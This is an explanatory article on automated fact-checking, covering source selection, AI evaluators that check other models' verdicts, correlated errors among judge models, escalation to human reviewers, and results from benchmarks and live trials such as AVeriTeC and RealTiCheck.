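A checker can start by blocking known propaganda sites, but the blocklist needs constant updating. Media Bias/Fact Check's *Pravda Network* counts at least 193 sites in that network, more than the 150 or so that Axios reported in March 2025. Blocked material can also arrive through trusted sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network among Wikipedia's sources and in Community Notes on X. A stricter approach is to allow only approved outlets. Limiting evidence to mainstream news has measurably improved the verdicts of a complete system, but it worsens gaps in local coverage.

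Filling the gaps would address the cause that Alyukov and colleagues identify. The political scientist Morgan Wack told NPR that AI tools are less accurate when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, and that fact-checks may greatly improve a model's answers once they are in its training data. Adding them to the training data takes time, so this does little to help with new stories.

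Until coverage improves, a warning that reliable results are scarce would be useful. Some search engines already display one, though not consistently. Alyukov and colleagues suggest passing these warnings on to chatbots, and Yang and Menczer suggest giving the model a credibility rating with each page. Neither study tested its proposal, but both proposals require few resources and would give the model information it often lacks.

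### Who should draw up the list?

Most of these defences require someone to decide which outlets are reliable. Critics of NewsGuard, many of them American conservatives, accuse it of helping to censor right-leaning outlets. The company denies this.

The argument for using professional raters is that they apply the same stated criteria to every outlet and mostly reach the same conclusions. Non-professionals may not judge outlets well. Loru and colleagues had 50 Italian volunteers browse news sites and judge whether each was reliable, and their answers were not meaningfully related to NewsGuard's ratings. However, this comparison assumes that NewsGuard was right.

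Professional raters may share the same blind spots, which would make agreement among six sets of ratings much weaker evidence, just as ten matching pages are much weaker evidence if they share an origin. Relying on raters also raises a question of accountability, because a private company's rating could decide which outlets an automated checker uses for millions of readers. The figures from Wenzel Neves and colleagues suggest that many Republicans would disagree with the choice. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest, since it sells ratings and publishes audits that show a need for them.

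A politically balanced group of ordinary people could rate sources instead of professionals. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found in 2019 that Americans' ratings of news sources varied with their politics, but that both sides' combined ratings correlated strongly with experts' ratings. X's Community Notes applies a related idea to individual notes. Combined ratings may be easier to defend than a company's list, although Republicans who distrust the sources experts favour would probably distrust the combined ratings too.

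The checker could name the source list its developer chose and show which sources it left out. A reader who distrusts NewsGuard, for example, could then open the excluded pages and judge them.

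## Can one AI be trusted to check another's verdict?

After a checker chooses its sources, a language model decides whether they support the claim, and it can get this wrong even when it has the right page. Having a person review every verdict would bring back the delay that automated checking is meant to remove, so many developers use a second model, an AI evaluator, to check the first one's verdicts. Whether this helps depends on what the evaluator is asked and whether it makes the same mistakes as the first model.

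### What the evaluator has to decide

| Task | What the evaluator receives | Alder Bridge example |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring one text | A text and a list of criteria | How accurate is this explanation, from 1 to 5? |
| Choosing between two | Two answers to the same question | Which of these two verdicts on the accident claim is better? |
| Comparing with a reference | An answer and a known correct one | Does this verdict match the one a fact-checker gave? |
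| Testing support | A sentence and a passage | Does the council's notice support "inspectors found cracks"? |

Reference answers are rare for web content, because a claim that a fact-checker has already settled hardly needs a new verdict. Testing whether a passage supports a claim doesn't require a reference answer, only the passage, which retrieval provides.

Some developers train small models only to check whether a document supports a claim. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes one with 770 million parameters, tiny by current standards. It reads a document and a sentence and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, with anything above 0.5 counted as "supported". Good training examples were scarce, so GPT-4 wrote many of them. For each fact in a claim, it wrote two sentences that support the fact only in combination, then built a document around them. Leaving out one of the sentences produced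 a similar document that didn't support the claim. For example, a document might give the date of the bridge closure as 3 March and mention elsewhere that 3 March was a Tuesday. Without the second detail, the document doesn't support the claim that the bridge closed on Tuesday.

MiniCheck had a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on supported and unsupported sentences) of 74.7 percent on ten datasets, compared with 75.3 percent for GPT-4. Checking the roughly 13,000 examples cost 24 cents with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

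Errors in the test data probably made the small model look better than it was. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, examined 1,749 examples from 14 datasets of this kind and found that 6.7 percent had the wrong label and 9.1 percent were ambiguous. In one ambiguous case, the answer depended on knowing that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. A larger version of MiniCheck scored slightly higher than OpenAI's o1 on the original data, but lower after the corrections, with a macro-F1 of 0.81 against o1's 0.85. MiniCheck was notably weaker on examples that required several steps of reasoning. A small model might therefore be good enough to check the date of the bridge closure, while the accident claim, which combines two sets of figures with the date of a budget cut, would need a larger one.

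### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Researchers usually test an evaluator by comparing its labels with people's. The share of matching labels can be misleading, because two graders who both label most sentences "supported" will often agree by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of matching labels and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose a person and an evaluator each label 80 of 100 sentences "supported" and 20 "unsupported". They both label the same 70 sentences "supported" and the same 10 "unsupported", so *p*ₒ is 0.80. Random labels with the same 80/20 split would match 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of the time, so *p*ₑ is 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, which is much less impressive than 80 percent agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than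 chance.

*FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) used Llama-3.1-70B to judge whether cited documents supported the sentences in AI-written reports. On a sample of 100 judgements, the model's average kappa with human assessors was 0.68, compared with 0.71 between two human assessors. The model therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, although the sample was small.

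A low kappa can also mean that the question is unclear. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), people and an AI evaluator judged whether a chatbot had given in when challenged. The evaluator's kappa with people was 0.41 to 0.47, but two people reached only 0.40 with each other.

### Is support easier to judge than truth?

An AI evaluator can check whether a passage supports a claim by reading the two together, but judging whether the claim is true may require facts it wasn't given. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 graded a student assistant's answers for groundedness, meaning support in the retrieved documents, and for correctness. Its agreement with human raters, measured by kappa, was 0.40 for groundedness and 0.14 for correctness, which it graded more generously than they did. This was a single test of one small assistant, but it compared the two tasks on the same answers.

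The results for claims about statistics support the same conclusion. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data*, Devasier, Putta and colleagues (2026) used a Qwen3 model to write roughly 104,000 claims from international economic and social data. When a smaller Qwen3 model judged some of the simplest claims from memory, it labelled 89 percent of them false and was right 49 percent of the time, no better than a coin toss.

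Devasier and colleagues also gave two evaluators, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3, the data behind each claim. In 16 percent of cases, at least one evaluator did not label the claim true. Many of these cases were not real errors. In a sample of 100, the usual cause was the way the data were presented, and most of Qwen3's "false" verdicts came from small rounding differences that the researchers deliberately allowed. If accidents on the Alder Bridge rose from 11 to 21, one evaluator might accept "doubled" and the other might reject it. Telling the evaluator how much rounding to accept should prevent some of these false alarms.

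The two evaluators gave the same label to 88 percent of the claims, but much of that agreement could be chance, because both labelled about nine in ten claims true. The published counts give a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of only 0.38. Joint approval didn't guarantee quality either. Native speakers reviewed 317 claims that both evaluators had approved and rated 87 percent of the English ones and 66 percent of the Hindi ones as good. The reviewers may have rejected some claims for poor wording rather than wrong facts.

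Comparing an answer with a reference is also fairly easy. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an evaluator compared answers to legal questions with official answers and agreed with people 88.3 percent of the time, which works out to a kappa of about 0.74. Nearly all its errors were rejections of acceptable answers (10.8 percent of cases) rather than approvals of bad ones (0.9 percent). In *AMA-Bench* (2026), an evaluator with reference answers matched human labels 92.7 percent of the time. By contrast, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that AI grades for a demanding Polish legal exam differed substantially from those of the human examiners.

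The easier task is also less useful to the reader, because a supported claim can still be false. Strong agreement with people doesn't show that an evaluator can detect falsehood either. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 rate how credible the sources in AI-written misinformation looked. After the researchers tuned its instructions to human ratings, it agreed with people very well. But its task was to judge appearances as people do, and its scores were largely unrelated to whether the articles' claims were supported.

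### Order, familiar text and missing knowledge

The order in which an evaluator reads two answers can influence which one it chooses. Developers often warn against this in the instructions, and the prompt reproduced in *TrustJudge* (2025) tells the model to "avoid any position biases". But when Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a similar prompt with nine models, all of them still favoured the answer labelled A, so the warning isn't enough. A developer can run each comparison in both orders and discard results that change, or avoid the problem by having the evaluator score one answer at a time.

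Evaluators also tend to favour their own writing. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that later research linked this preference to how familiar the text is to the model, and not only to which model family wrote it. If so, using a different company's model may not remove the bias. The bias could also lead evaluators to favour a polished press release over an awkwardly written local report, but these studies concern AI output, not human writing.

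An evaluator's own knowledge matters most when it has no evidence. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model as the judge, treating its answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key for grading other models. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake. The effect was stronger for models from the judge's own company. Models better than the judge scored too low, because their correct answers were marked wrong on questions the judge had got wrong.

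An evaluator whose training text describes the Alder Bridge as open could reject a correct verdict that the bridge has closed. Giving the evaluator the council's closure notice should help, but models sometimes override the evidence they are given, as Suzgun and colleagues found with news questions.

### The arithmetic of two checkers

A second checker is useful only if it is right when the first one is wrong. Suppose two checkers label each claim "true" or "false", and each checker is wrong about 10 percent of claims. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of claims.

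Errors are rarely independent, because some claims are hard for every model and models learn from much of the same text. The correlation between two checkers' errors, φ, is 0 if an error by one is no guide to whether the other is wrong, and 1 if they always fail on the same claims. When both have the error rate *p*, the share of claims on which both are wrong is

*p*² + φ*p*(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.1 and φ = 0.6, this gives 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.064, or 6.4 percent. For 1,000 claims, the results are:

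| | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong, so nobody notices | 10 | 64 |
| Only the first checker wrong | 90 | 36 |
| Only the second checker wrong | 90 | 36 |
| Both right | 810 | 864 |

If a person settled every disagreement correctly, 10 of the first checker's 100 errors would remain if the checkers were independent, and 64 if they were correlated, because a correlated second checker would expose only 36.

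More accurate checkers would help at least as much as more independent ones. Halving the correlation to 0.3 reduces the share of cases both checkers get wrong from 6.4 to 3.7 percent, while halving both error rates to 5 percent reduces it to 3.1 percent. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a version of the formula for checkers with different error rates. It also points out that two checkers can't both be wrong more often than the better one is, so one very accurate checker keeps shared errors rare however much the two have in common.

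### How often do models make the same mistakes?

A correlation of 0.6 between two models' errors is high but realistic. Kohli had nine models from seven developers label whether the first sentence in a pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, a task much like checking a claim against evidence. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and was highest, at 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

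Kohli converts the average correlation into an effective number of independent votes:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

With an average correlation of 0.39, nine judges count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. An unlimited number of judges with the same average correlation would count as 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine gave the same label, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all have been wrong together.

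Some of this overlap could come from the test, which deliberately included many sentences that people disagreed about. But even on items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 votes. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

Other kinds of task show similar overlap:

- Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance.
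- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.
- The forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

These figures are based on different measures, so they can't be ranked. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them, so progress in AI may not make errors more independent. Better models still make fewer errors, which reduces the number they can share.

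Gorbett and colleagues tested the situation a web checker would face, in which two models judge the same claims. Half of the claims in their test were false by design. On three datasets, typically between 8 and 37 percent of the claims that both models accepted were false. On simple factual statements, the figure was below 3 percent. Both figures would probably be lower on web pages where most claims are true, but the test shows that approval by two models can be weak evidence when the material is difficult.

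### Do judges from different companies help?

The usual remedy is to use models from different developers, but this helped little in Kohli's study. Pairs from the same developer had an average correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different developers. Each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different developers.

Gorbett and colleagues got much the same result when they used probes to read the models' verdicts from their hidden states. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

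A panel can still be better than a single judge chosen without testing. In Kohli's main test, the majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, while the nine judges averaged about 67.5 percent and the best one scored 71.8 percent. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. The Colombian law study found a similar gap. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of them. A developer who has labelled examples should therefore use them to find the best judge, while one without them gets some protection against a poor judge by using a vote.

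Adding more judges can't help with claims that all of them get wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models and found that on open-ended questions, they all failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the correlations between pairs of models would suggest.

### Evidence and opposite claims

Good evidence is a more promising remedy because it makes each judge more accurate, as reference solutions did for GPT-4 in Zheng and colleagues' mathematics test. But two judges that read the same misleading page can make the same mistake. Having each judge run its own search might make their errors more independent, provided the searches don't lead to copies of one report, but none of these studies tested that.

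A developer can also look for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, exactly one of which was true. For the Alder Bridge, the developer could separately submit "The bridge closed on Tuesday" and "The bridge did not close on Tuesday". A model that accepts both claims is wrong about one of them, and if two models each accept both, they share an error. The developer can detect these errors without knowing whether the bridge closed.

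After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer "yes", this test detected 30 to 78 percent of shared errors, depending on the dataset. It can't detect an error when a model consistently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. A model with outdated information that the bridge is open would probably do this.

### Passing uncertain cases to people

Having a person review a verdict is useful when the judges disagree. In Kohli's main test, the panel's majority was wrong 37 percent of the time when the judges disagreed at all, compared with 9 percent when they were unanimous. But they disagreed on 68 percent of the items, so a person checking only the disagreements would have had a lot to review and would still have missed the errors the judges agreed on.

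Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a method that lets the user choose how often the accepted judgements must agree with people. They used it for choosing between two AI-written texts. It works as follows:

1. Collect a few hundred comparisons that people have already judged. This is the *calibration set*.
2. Have a model judge each comparison and estimate its confidence. To do this, the researchers prompt the model up to five times, each time with different examples of human choices, and average the probabilities it assigns to each answer. Confidence is low if the results conflict.
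3. Start with a very high confidence threshold and lower it gradually. At each step, calculate a cautious upper limit on how often the model disagrees with people above the threshold. Stop before this limit exceeds the permitted disagreement rate.
4. For new comparisons, accept the model's judgement if its confidence reaches the threshold. Otherwise try a stronger model with its own threshold, and leave the comparison undecided if no model is confident enough.

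The cautious limit allows for luck in a small sample. If a model disagreed with people on 10 of 200 calibration cases, the observed rate would be 5 percent, but the limit would be about 7.6 percent. That would satisfy a user who permits 10 percent disagreement but not one who permits only 5 percent.

The resulting guarantee is

P(model agrees with people | model gives a judgement) ≥ 1 − α.

Here α is the permitted disagreement rate. The guarantee can fail if the calibration set happens to be unrepresentative, but the method keeps the probability of this below a limit that the user also chooses. The limit was 10 percent in the experiments.

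Jung and colleagues tested the method on comparisons of chatbot answers, with a target of 85 percent agreement with people. When GPT-4 judged every comparison, it agreed with people only about 78 percent of the time. The new method judged 63 percent of the comparisons and met the target in 91 percent of 1,000 runs, as guaranteed. Trusting GPT-4 whenever it gave its answer a probability of at least 85 percent covered 95 percent of the comparisons but met the target in only 0.1 percent of runs. People also found the undecided comparisons harder, agreeing with each other 82 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the rest.

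If the same figures held for 1,000 web claims, people would have to review about 370, and up to 95 of the 630 automatic verdicts could differ from a person's. A stricter target would reduce those differences but leave more claims for people to review.

The guarantee covers agreement with people, not truth, so the people who label the calibration set need to be good at the task. For web claims, they would probably have to be fact-checkers, which makes the labels expensive. The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the calibration set. When Jung and colleagues calibrated the method on some chatbots and tested it on others, it still met its targets in more than 90 percent of runs, but moving from last year's health rumours to this week's bridge closure is a bigger change than switching chatbots. A news checker would need fresh labels regularly, and people should also review a random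 sample of its confident verdicts.

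## How well do complete systems judge claims nobody has checked before?

A complete system picks out claims, searches, chooses sources and gives verdicts, and a mistake at any step can make the verdict wrong. Researchers therefore need to test the whole system on claims whose verdicts they know. Most of those verdicts come from professional fact-checkers, who publish them online, where the system can find them too. The Alder Bridge item has no published verdict. Warren and colleagues point out that automated verdicts have limited use for new claims, which have no existing fact-check or ready-made evidence.

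### When the answer is already online

*Leakage* means that a system has access to the answer to a test question. A search can return the published fact-check, or the model may have learned the verdict from its training text. DeVerna and colleagues supplied PolitiFact's verdicts on purpose, to measure how much they would help, but a test with live web search can supply them by accident.

This may have happened to Sallami and Aïmeur (2026), who built Aletheia, a browser extension that searches again when its confidence is low. A reader enters a statement, and the system takes these steps:

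1. GPT-4 extracts the main claim and writes a Google query.
2. The system collects the top ten results and drops any from a list of 1,044 unreliable sites.
3. GPT-4 labels each remaining result as supporting the claim, contradicting it or unrelated to it.
4. A separate GPT-4 call combines the labels into a verdict (real, fake or not enough information) and a confidence score from 0 to 100.
5. If the score is below 50, or there is not enough information, the system writes a new query and repeats the process, for up to three rounds.

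A check takes 8 to 17 seconds. The table shows F1 scores on two sets of claims, PolitiFact and LIAR.

| Version | PolitiFact, true | PolitiFact, false | LIAR, true | LIAR, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| No repeat searches | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Up to three rounds | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.83 |

Aletheia gained little from more than three rounds of search. But fact-checkers had already rated the claims in both datasets, and the blocklist covers sites known for fake news, so it wouldn't exclude PolitiFact. A search could therefore return the published fact-check of the claim being tested, and each new query gave the system another chance to find it. For a claim first made this morning, all three rounds might find nothing. Like other checkers that search only when their confidence is low, Aletheia also can't correct mistakes it makes with high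 confidence.

Some researchers try to keep fact-checkers' verdicts out of the evidence a system sees. *RW-Post* (2025) describes a test that discards search results whose web addresses contain the name of a fact-checking organisation or a phrase such as "fact-check". A newspaper report that quotes the fact-checker's verdict would still get through. For *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025), Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya edited the evidence for 2,982 PolitiFact claims by hand, removing all analysis written after the claim and any hints from the annotators. Neither method can remove a verdict that the model learned in training, and only testing on claims newer than the model can rule that out.

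### Too many false claims

Tests built from fact-checks have another bias, because fact-checkers mostly choose claims they suspect are false. *Fact-check?* (2026) reports that only 8 percent of 118,112 verdicts from 39 organisations were "true". The share fell from 13 percent in 2015–2018 to 5 percent in 2022–2024. One exception is Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions and rated 74 percent of the claims it checked as true. The low share elsewhere therefore reflects how fact-checkers choose claims.

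A checker that tends to label claims false will score higher on a test made up mostly of false claims than on ordinary web pages. Suppose it correctly labels 90 percent of false claims but only 70 percent of true ones. If three-quarters of the test claims are false, it will be right 85 percent of the time. On web pages where 5 percent of claims are false, it would be right only 71 percent of the time, and most of its errors would be true claims labelled false.

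### What the AVeriTeC score counts

AVeriTeC, the collection of real-world claims on which the small detectors did poorly, partly addresses the leakage problem by requiring evidence from pages that predate the claim, which excludes any later fact-check of it. One annotator writes questions about the claim, answers them from the fact-checking article and the web, and gives a verdict. A second annotator, who sees only the claim and these answers, also gives a verdict. If the two verdicts differ, other annotators repeat the process, and claims that still cause disagreement are dropped.

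Researchers use AVeriTeC for *shared tasks*, contests in which teams run their systems on the same claims. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the first. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) describes the second, which used 1,000 claims from 2024. Systems had to label each claim "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". The last label applies, for example, to a claim that the United States had succeeded in reducing greenhouse gas emissions, which was true for some years and false for others.

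A correct verdict earns a point only if the system also found adequate evidence. An AI evaluator splits the annotators' evidence into single facts and computes

recall = facts that the system's evidence supports ÷ all facts in the annotators' evidence.

A correct verdict earns a point only if the system's recall of the annotators' evidence is above 0.5. Suppose the annotators' evidence on the Alder Bridge accidents consists of four facts: the number of accidents before the budget cut, the number after it, the cut itself and its date. A system that found only the two accident figures would have a recall of exactly 0.5, so it would get no point even for a correct verdict.

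The winning system, from the team AIC CTU, scored 33 percent, compared with 27 percent for the runner-up and 20 percent for the organisers' baseline. All the systems had to use open models small enough to run on a single graphics processor and take no more than a minute per claim on average, so the scores do not show what the largest models could do. When the organisers put GPT-4o into the winning system, its score fell to 27 percent, but nobody had adapted the system to that model.

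The seven teams averaged 30 percent on claims about events and properties but only 16 percent on claims about numbers, such as the one about accidents. No system scored above 10 percent on claims labeled "not enough evidence", and four of the seven earned no points on them at all. That is a serious weakness for a news checker, since many new claims have little evidence either way. It has little effect on a system's contest score, because only 4 percent of the claims had that label, while 72 percent were labeled "refuted". Some teams' systems never used the rarer labels.

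A system that scored 33 percent may have given the right verdict on more than 33 percent of the claims, because the score can miss correct verdicts reached from memory or from good evidence that the annotators had not used. When people reviewed a sample, they judged almost 80 percent of the retrieved evidence mostly or very relevant to the claim, although about 18 percent of it covered none of the annotators' evidence.

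In another respect, the contest was easier than real checking because the teams searched a prepared store of about 1,000 web addresses per claim, which included the annotators' own sources. The organisers had found many of the other pages with queries based on the annotators' questions and answers, and a checker working on a new claim has no such answers to use. In a test on 20 claims, searching the web for the claim itself found complete evidence for six, while the organisers' full set of queries found it for 19.

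The 2025 scores can't be compared with those from 2024 because the scoring method changed. The 2024 method, described in *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024), measured how many words a system's evidence shared with the annotators' evidence. Akhtar and colleagues note that this had almost no correlation with human ratings. The 2025 score had a modest correlation, about 0.4, with human ratings of how much of the annotators' evidence a system had covered.

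The latest contest in the series covers claims that combine an image with text. Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026) report a winning score of 55 percent in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*. On the leaderboard in *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (2026), the second system scored 54 percent, AIC CTU's scored 35 percent and the baseline scored 11 percent. The rise from 33 to 55 percent does not measure progress, because this time teams could use web search and checked a different kind of claim.

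### Do the best systems stay good on other subjects?

Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, tested AIC CTU's winning system and SANCTUARY, which finished third in the 2025 contest, on four sets of claims. The sets include SciFact (scientific claims written by experts), ClimateFEVER (real-world climate claims) and ClimateCheck (climate claims from social media posts, to be checked against 394,000 scientific abstracts). For comparison, they trained a simple program on each set to predict a verdict from the claim's words alone, without evidence. The table shows macro-F1.

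| System | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateFEVER | ClimateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the claim only | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-70B with search results | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| AIC CTU | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| SANCTUARY | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.31 |

SANCTUARY beat the contest's winner on every set because this table counts only verdicts. On AVeriTeC, the winner did no better than the program that had no evidence, and on ClimateCheck that program beat both systems by a wide margin. It had learned from other claims in the same set, whose wording evidently reveals a good deal about the verdict, so it would probably do badly on claims from elsewhere. But if a fact-checking system can't beat it, the system's results don't show that its evidence helps.

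Search results raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by 22 percentage points on AVeriTeC but lowered it by 24 points on ClimateCheck, where informal posts share few words with the abstracts and the search often returned the wrong ones. Replacing the search results with the annotators' evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points for both Llama models on all four datasets. Better search would therefore help more than a better model, at least with models of this kind.

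Usmanova and colleagues also tried an agent (a program in which a model decides what to do next) that could search again when unsure. On AVeriTeC, it did better than a single search but far worse than with the annotators' evidence. This supports repeated searching better than Aletheia's results do, because AVeriTeC's evidence predates the claims.

### RealTiCheck and claims less than a day old

The most direct test of new claims comes from Arya and colleagues, who presented RealTiCheck at a computer security conference in November 2026. It combines web search with a language model that performs narrow, well-defined tasks:

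1. Search the web for news about the claim.
2. Filter the results, keeping only relevant documents, only mainstream news, or only documents that meet both conditions.
3. Decide whether each remaining document supports the claim.
4. Label the claim "supported" if the share of supporting documents reaches a threshold, and "not supported" otherwise.

RealTiCheck had a macro-F1 of 0.81 on existing benchmarks, higher than comparable earlier systems. Restricting the evidence to mainstream news improved macro-F1 by 5.9 percent, restricting it to relevant documents by 14.7 percent, and doing both by 19.1 percent. The larger gain from relevance fits the finding by Suzgun and colleagues that chatbots often rely on pages about the right topic with the wrong details. The combined gain is nearly the sum of the separate gains, so the two filters probably remove mostly different documents.

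Arya and colleagues were surprised that a majority vote among the documents often did worse than an adjustable threshold. A majority vote is a threshold fixed at about 50 percent, which is probably too strict for a detail that only some reports mention. Suppose RealTiCheck finds eight reports on the Alder Bridge closure, and three of them mention the cracks. Only 37.5 percent of the documents support the claim about cracks, so a majority vote would label it "not supported", although none of the reports contradicts it. A threshold of 25 percent would accept it, but would also label a false claim "supported" if two careless reports out of the eight supported it.

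The benchmark answers could still leak to the models, so the researchers also ran a live trial. Over six days, they paid seven professional fact-checkers to judge 174 claims that were less than 24 hours old, using the evidence available at the time. Most of these claims probably had no published fact-check, and the models could not have learned the answers in training.

| Setting | Result for "supported" verdicts |
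|---|---|
| Threshold of 75 percent | Precision of 0.88 |
| Threshold of 25 percent | F1 of 0.83 |
| Only claims on which the fact-checkers were unanimous | F1 of 0.87 |

An editor might prefer the stricter threshold on a normal day and the looser one during an election, when missing something could be worse than a few extra errors.

All three figures concern supported claims, so they don't show how well RealTiCheck recognises unsupported ones. F1 for a single verdict can also be high simply because that verdict is common. If 70 percent of the claims were supported, software that labelled every claim "supported" would have an F1 of 0.82, almost the same as RealTiCheck's 0.83. The precision of 0.88 is better evidence of skill, because the same software would have a precision of only 0.70. With 174 claims, any of these figures could easily be off by several points.

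Even so, the trial is the best evidence so far that a complete system can be useful on the first day of a story by confirming what news organisations have already reported. RealTiCheck depends on that reporting, so it would have little evidence about the Alder Bridge closure if only one local newspaper had reported it.

### Do people and models agree on new claims?

The fact-checkers in the trial did not always agree, which limits how well any system could match them. Finished fact-checks seem to conflict much less. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (2023) compared articles by Snopes and PolitiFact and, after adjusting the ratings somewhat, found only one real conflict among 749 matching claims. Snopes and PolitiFact could take days and choose claims they were able to settle. Disagreement on the first day may therefore come more from limited evidence than from different standards. If so, some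 of the verdicts used to grade RealTiCheck could change as more evidence appears.

Leading AI models also disagree with one another. In Lenz's *Beyond Benchmarks*, a study by a company that runs a fact-checking platform, five models rated 1,000 user-submitted claims on a five-level scale from "True" to "False" and disagreed on 63 percent of them. Some of these disagreements could be as small as one level, and the company has an interest in showing that a single chatbot is not enough. Still, models that perform about equally well on public benchmarks evidently give different answers to many of the questions people actually ask.

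### False stories that are hard to settle

RealTiCheck's trial used claims from one ordinary week. Someone who wants to deceive a checker can write claims that are harder to settle. Huang and colleagues studied this in VEX-Bench, for which they had seven language models write 5,880 misleading articles on 60 topics in fields such as health, politics and finance. An AI evaluator scored each article from 1 to 5 on five qualities:

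- how many specific, checkable claims it makes
- how much harm it could do if people believed it
- how authoritative its sources look
- how much it resembles real journalism
- how much work it would take to verify

An article that scores highly on all five looks urgent and credible, so an editor with limited time may choose to check it and then be unable to determine whether it is true.

Many of the invented articles combined real institutions, such as the US Federal Reserve, with people who do not exist. A false story about the Alder Bridge might quote a made-up inspector from the real council. A search would confirm that the council exists and find nothing about the inspector, but that would not prove the inspector was invented, because most council employees have no web page. A checker limited to public sources could only answer "not enough information", and someone would have to phone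 the council to find out.

Huang and colleagues also had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 search the web for evidence on each article. The agent more often found insufficient evidence for claims in articles that the evaluator had rated hard to verify. This supports the ratings, although they measure how difficult an article looks, not how long a fact-checker would need to check it.

Distorted versions of real news cause a different problem, because most of their claims are still true. The agent found support for about 96 percent of the claims in the original articles, and for 83 percent of those in misleading versions generated with one method. A checker that rated a page by its share of supported claims would give such an article a good score. Finding the distortion might require comparing the article with the original report, and nothing would prompt a checker that treats each claim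 separately to look for that report.

Checking also costs more than writing. Each article cost an average of 1.5 US cents for a model to write and about 18 cents for the agent to check, with web searches accounting for two-thirds of the checking cost. Checking cost between 3.6 times as much as writing, for the most expensive writing model, and 169 times as much, for the cheapest. A checker can save money by checking each story once and reusing the verdict for every copy, but not when each false story is new.

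### An agent that checked 82 photos overnight

The systems tested above mostly use models that are now a year or more old. *Manual fact-checking is over* (Caulfield, 2026) gives an idea of what newer agents can do. Mike Caulfield, who has spent eight years building automated fact-checkers, developed an agent over about a month and adjusted it on a couple of hundred examples. In November 2026, he ran it overnight on 82 new photos from X, and by morning it had nearly finished.

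One picture supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children in 2004, buying the video game *San Andreas*. The agent found an interview from March 2011 in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It also identified Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind the children and found an announcement that the Xbox version would not go on sale in North America until June 2005. It concluded that the picture was fabricated. For a picture of the wrestler and actor John Cena in a red dress, the agent found the original photograph, taken on a film set in 2023, in which he wore a different outfit. It then matched details between the two pictures, such as a parked car and the pattern on a wall.

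The agent looked for inconsistencies in the picture and then found documents to test them, which goes well beyond comparing a claim with the top five search results. In many of the other checks, it relied on existing fact-checks because the photo was old or a variation on an old one. Caulfield considers this normal, since fact-checkers also spend much of their time linking new posts to earlier work.

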